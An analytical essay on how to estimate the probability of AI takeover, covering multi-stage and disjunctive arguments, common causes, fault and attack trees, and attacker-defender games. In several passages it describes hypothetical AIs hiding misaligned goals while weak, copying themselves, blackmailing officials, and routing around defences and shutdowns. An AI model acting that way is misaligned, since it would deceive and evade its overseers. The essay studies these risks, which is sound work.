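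Multiplying the stage probabilities gives the probability of reaching the outcome by passing every listed stage. If the outcome can happen without one of them, the true probability is higher. Silver's "Endgame" stage turned out to be avoidable because, as Arbital points out, Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that there was no fight at the party convention. Yudkowsky, writing before the convention, had not considered this problem important in Silver's case.

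The size of the error depends on how often an alternative works when a stage fails. Suppose a stage fails half the time, but in a fifth of those failures the process gets past it some other way. The stage should then count as 0.6 instead of 0.5, which raises the overall probability by a fifth. If all six stages were like this, the overall probability would rise from 1.6 to 4.7 percent.

Correcting for catastrophes outside the premises would probably change Carlsmith's estimate only slightly. It is hard to see how AI systems could take over if nobody built or deployed capable ones. The premise that alignment is hard looks less necessary, since many AI systems that each do what their owners want might still collectively leave people without control. Carlsmith allowed a percentage point or two for catastrophes outside his premises, which is noticeable next to an estimate of 5 percent but not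 enough to make it high.

People tend to neglect what a list leaves out. In experiments published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed students a fault tree, a branching diagram of the reasons a car might not start. Some students saw the full tree, which had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Others saw a version missing three of the main branches. All the students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they could see.

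Slovic and colleagues report that people moved only a small part of the failures from the missing branches into "all other problems", where they all belonged. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years of experience did somewhat better, but still gave the category only about half of what it should have had.

| Group | Missing branches | Share given to "all other problems" | Share consistent with the full-tree group |
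|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14% | 47% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 23% | 61% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 22% | 44% |

In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought that cars were less likely to fail to start at all.

These results support the charge about alternatives, because a forecaster who writes down one route to takeover may give too little weight to unlisted routes. They also suggest that a sceptic can make failure seem more likely by naming more ways to fail. But the experiments show only that estimates depend on how the list is divided, not whether the longer or the shorter list makes them more accurate, because the last column of the table comes from other people's guesses rather than repair records.

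### Avoiding extreme probabilities

If people prefer probabilities near the middle, multiplying enough stages can make any outcome look unlikely. If the correct probability for each of ten stages is 99 percent, the total is about 90 percent, but a cautious forecaster who never goes above 90 percent for any stage gets at most 35 percent. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

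He illustrates the problem with the market's view of Trump in March 2016. A total of about 74 percent requires roughly a 90 percent chance of winning enough delegates and then an 80 percent chance at the convention. Either estimate might have seemed overconfident on its own, especially to readers who knew that people are often wrong when they say they are 90 percent sure.

Psychologists have found evidence both for and against a reluctance to give extreme probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of people about 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. For each quantity, people named a value that they thought had a 10 percent or a 90 percent chance of being too high. A second group saw the first group's median answers and stated the odds that each value was above the true one. If the groups had agreed, these odds would have been 9 to 1, but the median was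 3 to 1, a probability of 75 percent instead of 90. Multiplying six stages at 75 percent instead of 90 would reduce the total probability from 53 percent to 18 percent.

However, when Tversky and Kahneman checked the answers against the facts, they found that the first group had been too certain and the second not certain enough. They suspected that people asked for odds start from 50–50 and adjust too little. This is some support for Yudkowsky, since a stage-by-stage forecaster also has to put a probability on a stated event.

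Slovic and colleagues found the reverse when they asked people which of two causes of death was more common and what the odds were that they were right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73 percent of the time, and at a million to one only 90 percent. They gave extreme probabilities too readily. Telling every forecaster to be bolder at every stage would therefore be a mistake. That advice may help someone who has read a lot about overconfidence, but someone with a favourite theory may need to be more cautious.

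The direction of the errors matters more than their size. If each of the six probabilities in a chain is 10% too low, their product is about half what it should be. If some are too high and others too low, the errors partly cancel.

### The opposite mistake

People who do not multiply the stage probabilities tend to overestimate the probability of the whole chain, as they did with the marble bets in Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973). When Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny gave people more experience with the separate events in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (2013), the participants' estimates for the combinations followed the true probabilities more closely but were still too high.

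A combination of events cannot be more probable than any one of them, but people sometimes judge that it is, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, report that people make this mistake at least 80 percent of the time for some events and very rarely for others. For example, a story in which an AI copies itself to rented computers, blackmails an official and then seizes a power grid may sound more believable than the claim that an AI will seize a power grid.

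Yudkowsky originally called the multiple-stage fallacy the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", because sceptics can cite the conjunction fallacy to make almost any event look improbable. A vivid story can seem more likely than it is, and multiplying the probabilities of its stages is the right way to correct for this, provided that those probabilities are accurate.

### The case for using stages

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid however many stages there are. A forecast made this way can go wrong only if its numbers are bad or if someone presents the chance of passing every stage as the total chance of the outcome. The word "fallacy" can obscure this, and several commenters on the forum copy of Yudkowsky's post complained that the word lets people dismiss any multi-stage argument without pointing to a mistake.

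The blogger Jeff Kaufman, one of the post's targets, had the same complaint. Yudkowsky called Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work for him an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. For cryonics to work, an organisation would have to freeze Kaufman after his death, and people in the future would have to be able to revive him. His estimate listed many things that could go wrong.

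Jeff Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that his probabilities were already conditional, as a footnote in the original had explained. His figure for the cryonics organisation going out of business, for instance, assumed that society had not collapsed first. He had considered alternative routes but thought them much less likely than the main one. He gave physical revival, for example, less than a 0.1 percent chance, compared with scanning the brain and running it on a computer. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, saying that he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if his estimate had exceeded a threshold he chose in advance.

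He conceded that his first version, which he later corrected, included so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75 percent chance of failure. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine several surprising successes and fully absorb what they would mean. He had tried to, for example by assuming that if anyone could scan his brain, computers would probably be cheap enough to run it. He considers this difficulty a reason to take such estimates less seriously.

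A commenter on Yudkowsky's post described a dependence between stages that Kaufman might still have missed. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3 percent chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, a likely reason is that cryonics had become large and successful, which would also make people more likely to develop the technology for revival. A forecaster can label every number conditional and still overlook a common cause like this, particularly with around 30 numbers to adjust.

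Kaufman also defends the method more generally, saying it works in business. Companies often estimate what share of potential customers will complete each step towards a purchase, then multiply these shares. He says the results are imperfect but much better than guessing the final figure directly. Another commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time.

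The business example is hard to apply to AI takeover. A company can count the people who put an item in their basket and see how many of them pay, so its figure for the last step is already conditional on the earlier ones. Nobody has a sample of worlds in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, so a takeover forecaster has to imagine such a world and estimate how likely the later steps would be in it.

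Kaufman asked for more examples of the method succeeding or failing, since Yudkowsky had offered only two. The debate most needs a large set of old forecasts, some made in stages and some directly, to test whether stages tend to produce estimates that are too low. Silver's forecast is only one example of the problem, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is.

### The charge against the 2.6 percent estimate

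Harms accuses Bentham's Bulldog of committing the multiple-stage fallacy when he argues that five possible safeguards must all fail for AI to cause a catastrophe. Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated this objection, and in a passage Harms quotes, he says that for each safeguard, he explicitly assumed that the others had failed. He distinguishes his case from Silver's because if Trump had passed three stages, he would very likely have passed the rest, whereas a misaligned AI might still fail to kill everyone. He also notes that people can make the opposite mistake of failing to multiply.

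Harms accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but argues that calling an estimate conditional does not make it a good conditional estimate. He objects in particular to a remark by Bentham's Bulldog that, on "the outside view", many of the steps are quite uncertain. The outside view means judging a case by general experience instead of its details. Harms thinks it is of little use late in a chain of stages, where the forecaster is supposed to imagine a specific and unusual world.

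He illustrates this with a chain that leads to the opposite conclusion. To survive superintelligent AI for a hundred years, humanity has to survive it in each separate year. Someone who knows nothing specific about 2093 might think a 99 percent chance of surviving that year is reasonable. Assigning 99 percent to each of the hundred years gives a 63 percent chance that AI kills everyone, and that figure comes almost entirely from dividing the century into years.

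One estimate in Bentham's Bulldog's chain may be too high. He gives better alignment methods a 70 percent chance of working if ordinary training has failed, the same chance he gives ordinary training. The failure of ordinary training would suggest that alignment is hard, which should lower the chance that other methods work. He may have already lowered his estimate for this reason, from 85 percent for example, but the published number does not show whether he did.

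A stronger common cause could change the result considerably. Suppose the failure of ordinary training meant that better methods had only a 40 percent chance of working. An AI that still had the wrong goals after all that effort might also be good at hiding them, which could reduce the chance of a shutdown after a near miss from 60 to 40 percent. The total would then be

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.078,

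or three times the published estimate. But repeated alignment failures might instead alarm people and make a shutdown more likely, which would lower the total. The charge of a fallacy cannot settle which effect is larger. Someone has to argue about how well a misaligned AI could hide and how governments would react.

Harms also lists disasters that the chain might omit. People might misuse an AI that obeys them, one rogue system might do enormous harm even if most were well aligned, and competition might gradually push people out of power. Bentham's Bulldog covers misuse in his separate 8 percent for other AI catastrophes, so leaving it out of this chain is not a mistake. The other two could add to the total if he didn't mean his stages to include them.

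### A checklist for a chain

These checks apply to optimistic and pessimistic chains alike:

- For each stage, write down its probability viewed from today and its probability given the earlier stages. If the two are always the same, ask why the earlier stages would have taught the forecaster nothing.
- Before estimating a late stage, describe the most likely explanation for the earlier ones having happened. Check whether it makes the late stage easier or harder.
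- Try to describe the outcome happening without each stage in turn. If a plausible way exists, estimate it and add it.
- Look for stages that deserve 95 or 99 percent, or 1 or 5 percent. A chain made up entirely of middling numbers may reflect the forecaster's caution more than the subject.
- Merge similar stages and estimate again, as Carlsmith did when he reduced six premises to three. A large change means that the total depends on how the forecaster divided up the event.
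- Estimate the outcome directly, without looking at the product. If the two figures are far apart, find the stage responsible before trusting either.

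## Arguments from many routes to disaster

Carlsmith's chain lists things that must all happen before AI takes power from humanity. Nate Soares, who gave the highest risk estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, thinks that many things must all go right for humanity to survive. If he is right, a single failure is enough for disaster, and multiplying the probabilities makes survival, not takeover, look unlikely.

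### What has to go right

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) suspects that Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate mostly reflects the number of premises in the argument. A forecaster who gives every premise about 50 percent would get 1.6 percent with six premises and 12.5 percent with three. Carlsmith's estimate falls between these two results.

Carlsmith had also written a version about avoiding catastrophe, which came to 95 percent. Soares did not accept this as a check, because it listed ways to be safe, any one of which would be enough. A forecaster who gave six such ways 50 percent each would put the chance of safety at 63 in 64, which is the first calculation in different words. A real check, in his view, would list what survival requires. In his example, humanity reaches 2070 only if

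- it has at least 20 years to prepare (50 percent),
- alignment turns out to be fairly easy (75 percent), and
- AI researchers take alignment seriously and handle it competently (60 percent).

The chance of survival is then 22.5 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is 77.5 percent. Soares did not endorse these numbers but used them to show that the same modest uncertainty can make catastrophe look unlikely or likely, depending on whether one lists the requirements for catastrophe or for survival.

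In a 2022 post he set out a fuller argument and put the risk above 90 percent:

1. There has to be a way of using AI that stops anyone else's AI from destroying the world. A leading organisation has to know about it and have enough time to build an aligned system and use it. Governments must not get in the way.
2. Alignment researchers have to be closely involved in building the AI. They have to see every lethal problem in time to solve it, and do much of the work before they have a truly powerful system to study.
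3. The organisation has to care about alignment, tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, notice warning signs, and avoid splitting up or leaking its technology.
4. Humanity needs all of this, so a failure at any point leads to catastrophe.

The post lists about 16 requirements. If each independently had a 90 percent chance of being met, humanity would have a 19 percent chance of surviving. Soares doesn't multiply the probabilities this way, because he thinks the requirements all depend on how competent people and institutions are. He accepts that adding problems to the list can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about human competence. But he considers that chance small, and cites the American government's ban on private Covid testing as evidence.

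His estimate therefore depends mainly on that judgement and much less on the length of the list. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40 percent chance that institutions will rise to the occasion, and that each of the 16 requirements would then have a 99 percent chance of being met. Humanity's chance of survival would be at least 34 percent, even if it had no chance when institutions failed to do so.

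Carlsmith questioned whether survival needs everything on such a list. In the three-part example, a mediocre research community might still solve an easy version of the problem. If humanity had a 30 percent chance of surviving when any of the three was missing, its overall chance would rise from 22.5 to 46 percent. Soares's later post similarly concedes that good enough technical solutions might make up for a badly run organisation.

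Carlsmith thinks that only some claims have many requirements, and that a good argument reflects this. "Lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery" requires three unlikely events however anyone words it. By this test Carlsmith's chain does better than Soares's list, because it is hard to imagine a takeover without capable AI but fairly easy to imagine surviving despite a few leaks and some office politics.

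That doesn't make Soares's estimate too high, because his 77 percent came from the three-premise version of Carlsmith's chain, without any list of survival requirements. He then tried the six-premise version, got 69 percent, and took the drop as a sign that the longer chain had biased even him.

### Several ways to take each step

The researcher Kaj Sotala looks for different ways an AI could cause a disaster. In a 2018 summary of his work, he complains that most discussion follows a single story, in which a research group builds an AGI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Refuting that story would rule out only one route to disaster.

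*Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019) describes different ways for an AI to become dangerously capable, to gain the freedom to act, and to decide when to turn against people. For example, an AI might become capable by improving itself, by running ever faster, or by using spare computing power as soon as someone finds the right software. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) also describes people gradually handing over control because AI makes up a growing share of the economy. An AI that gained some power this way could later find a faster way to gain the rest.

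The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Yudkowsky work, applies the pattern only to AI's abilities. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), MIRI argues that AI has many possible advantages over human scientists, such as speed and mathematical skill, and that any one of several would be enough for it to overtake people quickly.

These lists give alternative ways to complete particular steps, rather than complete routes to disaster. Suppose a takeover needs an AI with the ability, the freedom and the motive, and there are four ways to get each, all independent and each with a probability of 0.2. The AI gets each of the three with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59, and gets all three with probability 0.59³, or about 0.21.

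Picking one way from each list gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 routes, each with a probability of 0.2³, or 0.008. These routes are not independent, because each way of taking a step appears in 16 of them, and when it fails, all 16 fail. Treating the routes as independent makes the total probability 0.40, nearly twice the right answer.

### Overrated routes

A forum writer proposed the name "reverse multiple-stage fallacy" for making an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen and slightly overestimating the probability of each. The table assumes the routes are independent.

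| Probability given to each route | Total for 10 routes | Total for 30 routes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% |

If the correct probability for each route is 2 percent, a forecaster who is uneasy about going below 10 percent for any route will turn an even chance of disaster into near-certainty. Few people do this calculation. More often they call the case for disaster "disjunctive" and leave the reader to imagine a large total, which makes the error harder to find.

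Yudkowsky's three charges in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* have counterparts here, and the most important is again the failure to allow for a common cause. Take six possible routes to disaster, each with a probability of 0.5. If they are independent, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5⁶, or 98 percent. If they instead share the kind of common cause described for six stages, so that each has a probability of 0.9 in half of the possible worlds and 0.1 in the other half, the probability of disaster is

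1 − (0.5 × 0.1⁶ + 0.5 × 0.9⁶) = 0.73.

Disaster is almost certain in the dangerous worlds and has a probability of 47 percent in the safer ones. If each route's probability is 0.99 in the dangerous worlds and 0.01 in the safer ones, instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the total probability of disaster falls to 53 percent, barely more than for a single route. Ignoring a common cause made Trump's chance of passing all six of Silver's stages look too low, and the same mistake makes the chance of disaster by at least one of six routes look too high.

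So it matters whether AI risk has a common cause of this kind. Soares thinks human competence is one. Carlsmith was less sure, because the difficulty of alignment has little to do with when AGI arrives or how well governments respond. He thought the better candidate was whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right about AI in general. That would link a forecaster's estimates even if the events themselves were mostly unrelated.

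### Two dozen changes at once

In a dialogue on the discussion site LessWrong, Zack Davis turns the multiple-stage charge against the pessimists. Doomimir, the pessimist in the dialogue, says that an AI may seem aligned while it is weaker than people, yet want to kill them once it is stronger. He supposes that two dozen things change between those two situations. Even if developers foresee three quarters of them, he argues, some of their solutions will fail on the first real test, and nobody will get a second try.

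Simplicia, the optimist, asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. If success requires alignment to survive 24 separate changes, and each has a 95 percent chance of going well, the chance that all of them go well is 0.95²⁴, or 29 percent. The right answer might be 90 percent, but to reach it a forecaster would have to give each change a 99.6 percent chance, which few people would dare to do.

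She compares this with a proof that computers can never make attractive pictures. A program would have to learn what hands look like, what birds look like, which colours go together, and so on, and it could fail at any of them. But image generators exist, because a program that learns one of these things well tends to learn the others too. Simplicia asks for a version of the argument that does not need 24 independent dangers. Doomimir calls the question stupid, and the dialogue ends.

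Readers gave better answers in the comments. One pointed out that nobody got image generation right on the first attempt. Early systems drew terrible hands, but this did no harm, and developers kept improving the systems. This is a good reply to the comparison, because Doomimir worries that the first serious failure might be fatal. But it doesn't show that the 24 dangers are independent.

Another reader suggested judging a team by its record, since a team that has foreseen every minor problem so far deserves more trust with a major one. A third questioned whether the dangerous situation has to arise. If monitoring and security improve as fast as AI does, a system that could have taken over today's world might be harmless by the time it is built. Developers would then have to keep their defences ahead of each new system, which the same reader thought would be no easier than alignment if progress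 stays fast.

Another version of Doomimir's argument does meet Simplicia's request. It needs only one change, that the AI has become able to defeat people. An AI with hostile goals has a reason to behave well while people could still defeat it, so good behaviour in earlier tests would be weak evidence of what it will do later. Whether developers are likely to produce such an AI is a hard question, but counting changes doesn't help to answer it.

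### Obstacles that many routes share

People who expect humanity to survive can make a similar list. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four ways for humanity to escape destruction. Technical barriers could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, people could ban the research, powerful AI could have goals that leave humanity alone, or people could reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Any one of these would be enough, so if each had a 50 percent chance given that the ones before it had failed, the probability of destruction would be about 6 percent.

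That number deserves the same suspicion as a long list of disasters, because safeguards can fail together, as the cooling systems at Browns Ferry did. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively found that they share many of the conditions in which they fail, though with notable differences. One shared condition is that developers are unwilling to accept the "safety tax", meaning the money or performance they give up to make a system safe.

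The same reasoning can favour the defenders. If most routes to takeover pass through the same difficult step, adding routes helps an AI very little. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argues that there are several such steps:

- AI systems will have flaws. All people have blind spots and all complex programs have bugs. Developers will remove the flaws that get in the way of an AI's normal work, but an AI has no normal work that consists of conquering the planet.
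- Plans for takeover will need experiments. Yudkowsky has imagined an AI designing tiny machines from proteins. Nobody can simulate such things exactly, so titotal expects the AI to need a lot of trial and error, which takes time and might attract attention.
- Some AIs will attack too early. An AI that expects a stronger rival with different goals to replace it soon may decide that a poor chance is better than none. Its failure would alert people and make the next attempt harder.

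This argument works only if each attempt has a very low chance of success, because there may be many attempts. In one of titotal's stories, only one AI in a billion is capable of world domination. Ten million independent attempts would then have about a 1 percent chance of producing at least one success. If one AI in a thousand were capable, ten thousand attempts would almost certainly produce one. But the attempts would not be independent, and titotal's third point is that each failure should lower the next attempt's chance of success.

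One of the commenters' objections was that companies want AI that can plan, persuade people, break into computers, do research and run large organisations. Training an AI to do all that gives it a lot of practice at the skills a takeover needs, so its developers may remove many of the flaws titotal is counting on. This seems right for work on a computer but less convincing for laboratory experiments, where an AI may still have to wait for results however clever it is.

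Others doubted that there would be many early attacks, because an AI that attacked early would have to be smart enough to want power and form a plan, yet too foolish to see that the plan would fail. Soares similarly told Carlsmith that few AIs would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. He added that Covid had been a 10-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and that he expected people to waste it. Carlsmith replied that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people, it would lead to research bans and perhaps threats of war against countries that kept building such systems. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but thought it unlikely.

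Another objection is that if one AI fails to take over, somebody will build a better one. titotal answers that people can strengthen their defences in the meantime. If security and monitoring improve faster than AI does, the better AI is less likely to succeed than the one before it. That is possible, but it makes titotal's conclusion depend on how competent people are, as Soares's estimate does. titotal also expected AGI to be decades away, which would have left much more time to build these defences than now seems likely.

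Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) conclude in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that blocking an essential step lowers the risk from that route, but that a claim about the total risk requires checking for other routes and for weaknesses the routes share. Applying this to titotal's obstacles means checking whether each route really needs laboratory experiments or skills that an AI would not have practised. Sotala's gradual handover of control appears to need neither. An AI that can choose its route would also prefer those with the fewest obstacles.

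### When one careless developer is enough

Several companies and countries are developing powerful AI, and any of them could make a fatal mistake. If one misaligned system is enough to destroy the world, safety is a weakest-link problem because it depends on the least careful developer. A commenter on Soares's exchange with Carlsmith describes a scenario in which the leading company stops after realising that it cannot align its system, and then a runner-up that does not understand the danger deploys its own.

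Soares hopes to escape this structure by having one careful organisation build AGI first and use it to prevent anyone from deploying a dangerous AI. Safety would then have a strongest-link structure, because a single success would be enough. That organisation would need a long lead. Soares wrote in a 2022 post that either one organisation must be several years ahead, or every organisation capable of building AGI must be very cautious.

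Careful developers might also keep the careless ones in check without stopping them permanently. titotal imagines a world in which every rogue AI faces a thousand equally powerful safe ones. The programmer Vitalik Buterin makes a similar argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), which discusses a well-known AI takeover scenario. He objects that one AI's abilities grow rapidly in the scenario while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes, even though cancer and ageing are expected to be cured by 2029. Medicine that good should also help people survive an engineered disease.

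The table below shows how much this could matter. In it, each developer independently has a 5 percent chance of releasing an AI that tries to seize power, and the rest of the world has some chance of stopping each such AI.

| Number of developers | Takeover risk if nobody can stop a rogue AI | If others stop half of them | If others stop 90% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 12% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% | 5% |
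| 20 | 64% | 40% | 10% |

If defences stay the same, each additional developer increases the risk, much as adding people made Varian's weakest-link computer system less reliable. But 20 developers who can stop 90 percent of rogue AIs are slightly safer than five who can stop only half. More developers therefore make the world safer only if the improvement in defences outweighs the added chance of a mistake.

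One careless developer is most likely to be enough to cause a disaster if its AI is far ahead of the others, if the attack does its damage before anyone can respond, or if defence is much harder than attack. A fast-spreading engineered disease could be dangerous even when most of the world's AI is on humanity's side, because a vaccine still takes time to make and distribute. Careful developers have a better chance against an AI that has to spend months gathering money, computers and allies, because they can notice it and cut off its supplies.

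They also need AI systems that are safe. If every company uses similar alignment techniques, the flaw that made one system turn against people may also exist in the thousand systems meant to stop it. Dung and Mai therefore recommend prioritizing techniques that fail under different conditions, often even over more reliable ones that tend to fail together. Careful developers may also fall behind if their safety measures are expensive, which would leave the least careful company with the strongest AI.

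Governments could reduce the number of careless developers by restricting access to the most advanced models. But as *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) warns, reducing the risk of one disaster can increase the risk of another. Restricting AI to a few trusted groups gives those groups more power. Distributing it widely limits that power but also gives AI to more people who might misuse it. Restrictions can also keep good AI from people who would need it to defend themselves.

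## When an adversary can go around an obstacle

A rule that restricts access to advanced AI models stops a careless developer only if that developer has no other way to get a model. Someone who cannot buy access might steal a model or train one in a country without the rule. An AI seeking power could also look for alternatives. It would be an adversarial agent, meaning one that chooses its actions in response to the obstacles others create.

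A burglar who finds a new lock on the front door may try the windows. Accidents do not shift in this way, so strengthening a pipe does not make a worn valve next to it more likely to fail.

Suppose there are four ways past a barrier, with chances of success of 5, 5, 10 and 60 percent. A process that picks one at random succeeds 20 percent of the time, the average of the four. An agent that knows the odds picks the last and succeeds 60 percent of the time. With three such barriers in a row, the random process gets through 0.8 percent of the time and the agent 22 percent. Blocking the three worst ways past each barrier would not change the agent's chances.

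An agent that misjudges its options will do worse than this. Experiments are needed to show how well current AI agents find ways around barriers, but the logic applies to any agent that is fairly good at it.

Firms also go around obstacles, as shipping companies did when they adopted containers, but they usually obey the law and pay for what they use. An AI trying to seize power might steal and deceive, which would give it more ways around an obstacle, but each would be harder to use because people would be trying to stop it.

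### Finding the unavoidable conditions

Reliability engineers have a method for working out which obstacles matter. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) explains how to trace an unwanted event, such as the loss of a spacecraft, back to basic failures. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is just enough to cause the event, so it corresponds to a route. A minimal path set, for which the handbook suggests the clearer name "prevention set", is a group of failures whose prevention is just enough to rule the event out.

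Suppose an AI can reach a goal by doing A and B, or by doing A, C and D. These two combinations are the cut sets. The prevention sets are A alone, B with C, and B with D. If we block only B, the AI can still do A, C and D, but blocking A stops it because both routes need A. A is therefore an unavoidable condition, which engineers would call a prevention set with one member.

So one way to test any claimed bottleneck is to look for a complete route that avoids it. If there is one, the bottleneck alone cannot stop the agent, though it may add delay or expense.

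An unavoidable condition is not always the best thing to block. If A were the existence of capable AI, for instance, blocking it would also mean giving up the benefits, so people might prefer to block both B and C. Dziubiński and Goyal find a similar pattern in a model of infrastructure under attack in *How do you defend a network?* (2017). The attacker looks for places where removing a few nodes splits the network into pieces. The defender can respond by protecting at least one node in every group whose loss would cause such a split. Sometimes the defender's best choice is to leave a key node exposed and protect a larger set of other nodes, which Dziubiński and Goyal call the "queen sacrifice".

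Fault trees need two changes before they fit an adversary, one of which is in how the numbers are combined. Engineers typically estimate the probability of an accident by adding the probabilities of all the cut sets, because any of them might happen by chance. In an attack tree, which the security researcher Bruce Schneier described in 1999, the top of the diagram is the attacker's goal. When the attacker can choose between several methods, the cost is that of the cheapest, and when an attack needs several steps, their costs are added. The usual measures of security in this field, according to Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), include the cheapest, the most likely and the most damaging attack.

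*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of a safe. At its illustrative prices, the cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. If the owner paid that person enough to raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, because an attacker could hire thugs to threaten the person instead. Raising the person's pay further would not make the safe any more expensive to open.

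An adversary also makes omissions from the diagram more dangerous. NASA warns that a fault tree includes only the failures its analyst considers realistic. Omitting a very rare failure does little harm when the danger is an accident. But an adversary looks for routes that nobody thought to guard, so it may take one that the diagram omits. A condition may therefore look unavoidable only because the analyst did not think of a way around it.

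### One plan, four probabilities

Take a plan that needs three steps, each with a probability of 0.3 given that the earlier ones succeeded.

1. If there is only one way to do each step, the plan succeeds with probability 0.3³, or 2.7 percent.
2. If there are four independent ways to do each step, and the agent can try them all, it completes a step with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 0.76. The plan succeeds with probability 0.76³, or 44 percent.
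3. If one of the steps has only a single way, and the other two still have four, the probability is 0.76 × 0.76 × 0.3, or 17 percent.
4. Now give every step four ways again, but suppose that the agent has to try them in turn and that each failure has an even chance of ending the whole attempt, perhaps because somebody notices. A way fails without ending the attempt with probability 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35. The agent completes a step with probability 0.3 × (1 + 0.35 + 0.35² + 0.35³), or about 0.45, and the plan with probability 9 percent.

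In all four versions, each way of doing a step has a 30 percent chance of working. A sceptic who establishes that figure has not shown that the whole plan has a 2.7 percent chance, because the plan's chance also depends on how many ways there are to do each step and whether they fail together. Nor can a pessimist establish a 44 percent chance just by pointing to the many alternatives. If a common cause completely linked the four ways of doing each step, the plan's chance would again be 2.7 percent.

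The table extends the example to other levels of risk from failure.

| Chance that a failure ends the attempt | Four ways at each step | Unlimited ways at each step | Four ways at two steps, one way at the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% | 100% | 17% |
| 10% | 32% | 53% | 14% |
| 50% | 9.4% | 9.8% | 6% |
| 100% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

If half of all failures are fatal to the plan, going from four ways to an unlimited number adds less than half a percentage point to the chance of success. So a long list of alternatives is alarming mainly when the agent can fail unnoticed and try again. If one step can be done in only one way, the plan's total chance of success cannot rise above 30 percent, however many ways there are to do the other two steps.

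### Clark and Konrad's game

These calculations assume the defender's odds are fixed. In a real conflict, both sides decide where to put their effort, and each has to guess what the other will do.

In the 1980s, the Irish Republican Army bombed the Brighton hotel where Margaret Thatcher was staying, but she survived. The IRA then described the attacker's advantage in a statement, telling her that she would have to be lucky every time, whereas "we only have to be lucky once" (quoted in Arce, Kovenock and Roberson, 2012, *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies*).

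Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, analyse this situation as a game with the following assumptions:

- The defender has several fronts and wins only by holding all of them. The attacker wins by taking at least one.
- Both sides decide at the same time how much effort to put into each front. They pay for that effort whether or not it succeeds.
- A side's chance of winning a front is its share of the total effort there. If the defender spends 3 and the attacker 1, the defender holds that front with probability 0.75.
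- Luck on one front is independent of luck on the others.

Suppose there are n fronts, and winning is worth D to the defender and A to the attacker. As long as D is at least (n − 1) × A, each side spreads its effort evenly across the fronts. The defender's share of the effort on each front is D/(A + D), so its chance of holding them all is (D/(A + D))ⁿ. If there are too many fronts for D to meet that condition, the defender sometimes surrenders without spending anything.

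The table gives the results when winning is worth 200 to the defender and 40 to the attacker.

| Fronts | Chance that the defender surrenders at once | Chance that the defender holds every front | Defender's average gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 83% | 139 |
| 2 | 0% | 69% | 93 |
| 4 | 0% | 48% | 32 |
| 6 | 0% | 33% | 0 |
| 10 | 44% | 19% | 0 |

A defender who cares five times as much about winning as the attacker, and spends five times as much, is the favourite on each of four fronts but still loses slightly more than half the time. This is because effort on one front is wasted unless all the others hold. Each additional front adds to the defender's costs and makes spending on the others less likely to matter. Clark and Konrad find that the defender's gain falls to zero when there are many fronts, even if defence has an advantage on each one.

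With six fronts, the defender still holds all of them a third of the time, but its average gain is zero because the costs cancel out the benefit.

An attacker who fails in this game loses only the effort, and the game then ends. Nobody arrests the attacker, repairs the weakness or shuts down similar systems. An AI that expected people to do these things would have more to lose from a failed attempt than the attacker in the game does.

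The result also depends on how effort determines who wins. Kovenock and Roberson studied a version in which the side that puts more effort into a front always wins it. The attacker then does best to strike at most one front, chosen at random, with an unpredictable amount of force. The defender guards either every front or none. In *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, Kovenock and Roberson (2010) attribute the difference to luck. A predictable attack can still work when the outcome is uncertain, but when the stronger side always wins, a defender who could predict the attack would need only slightly more force to defeat it.

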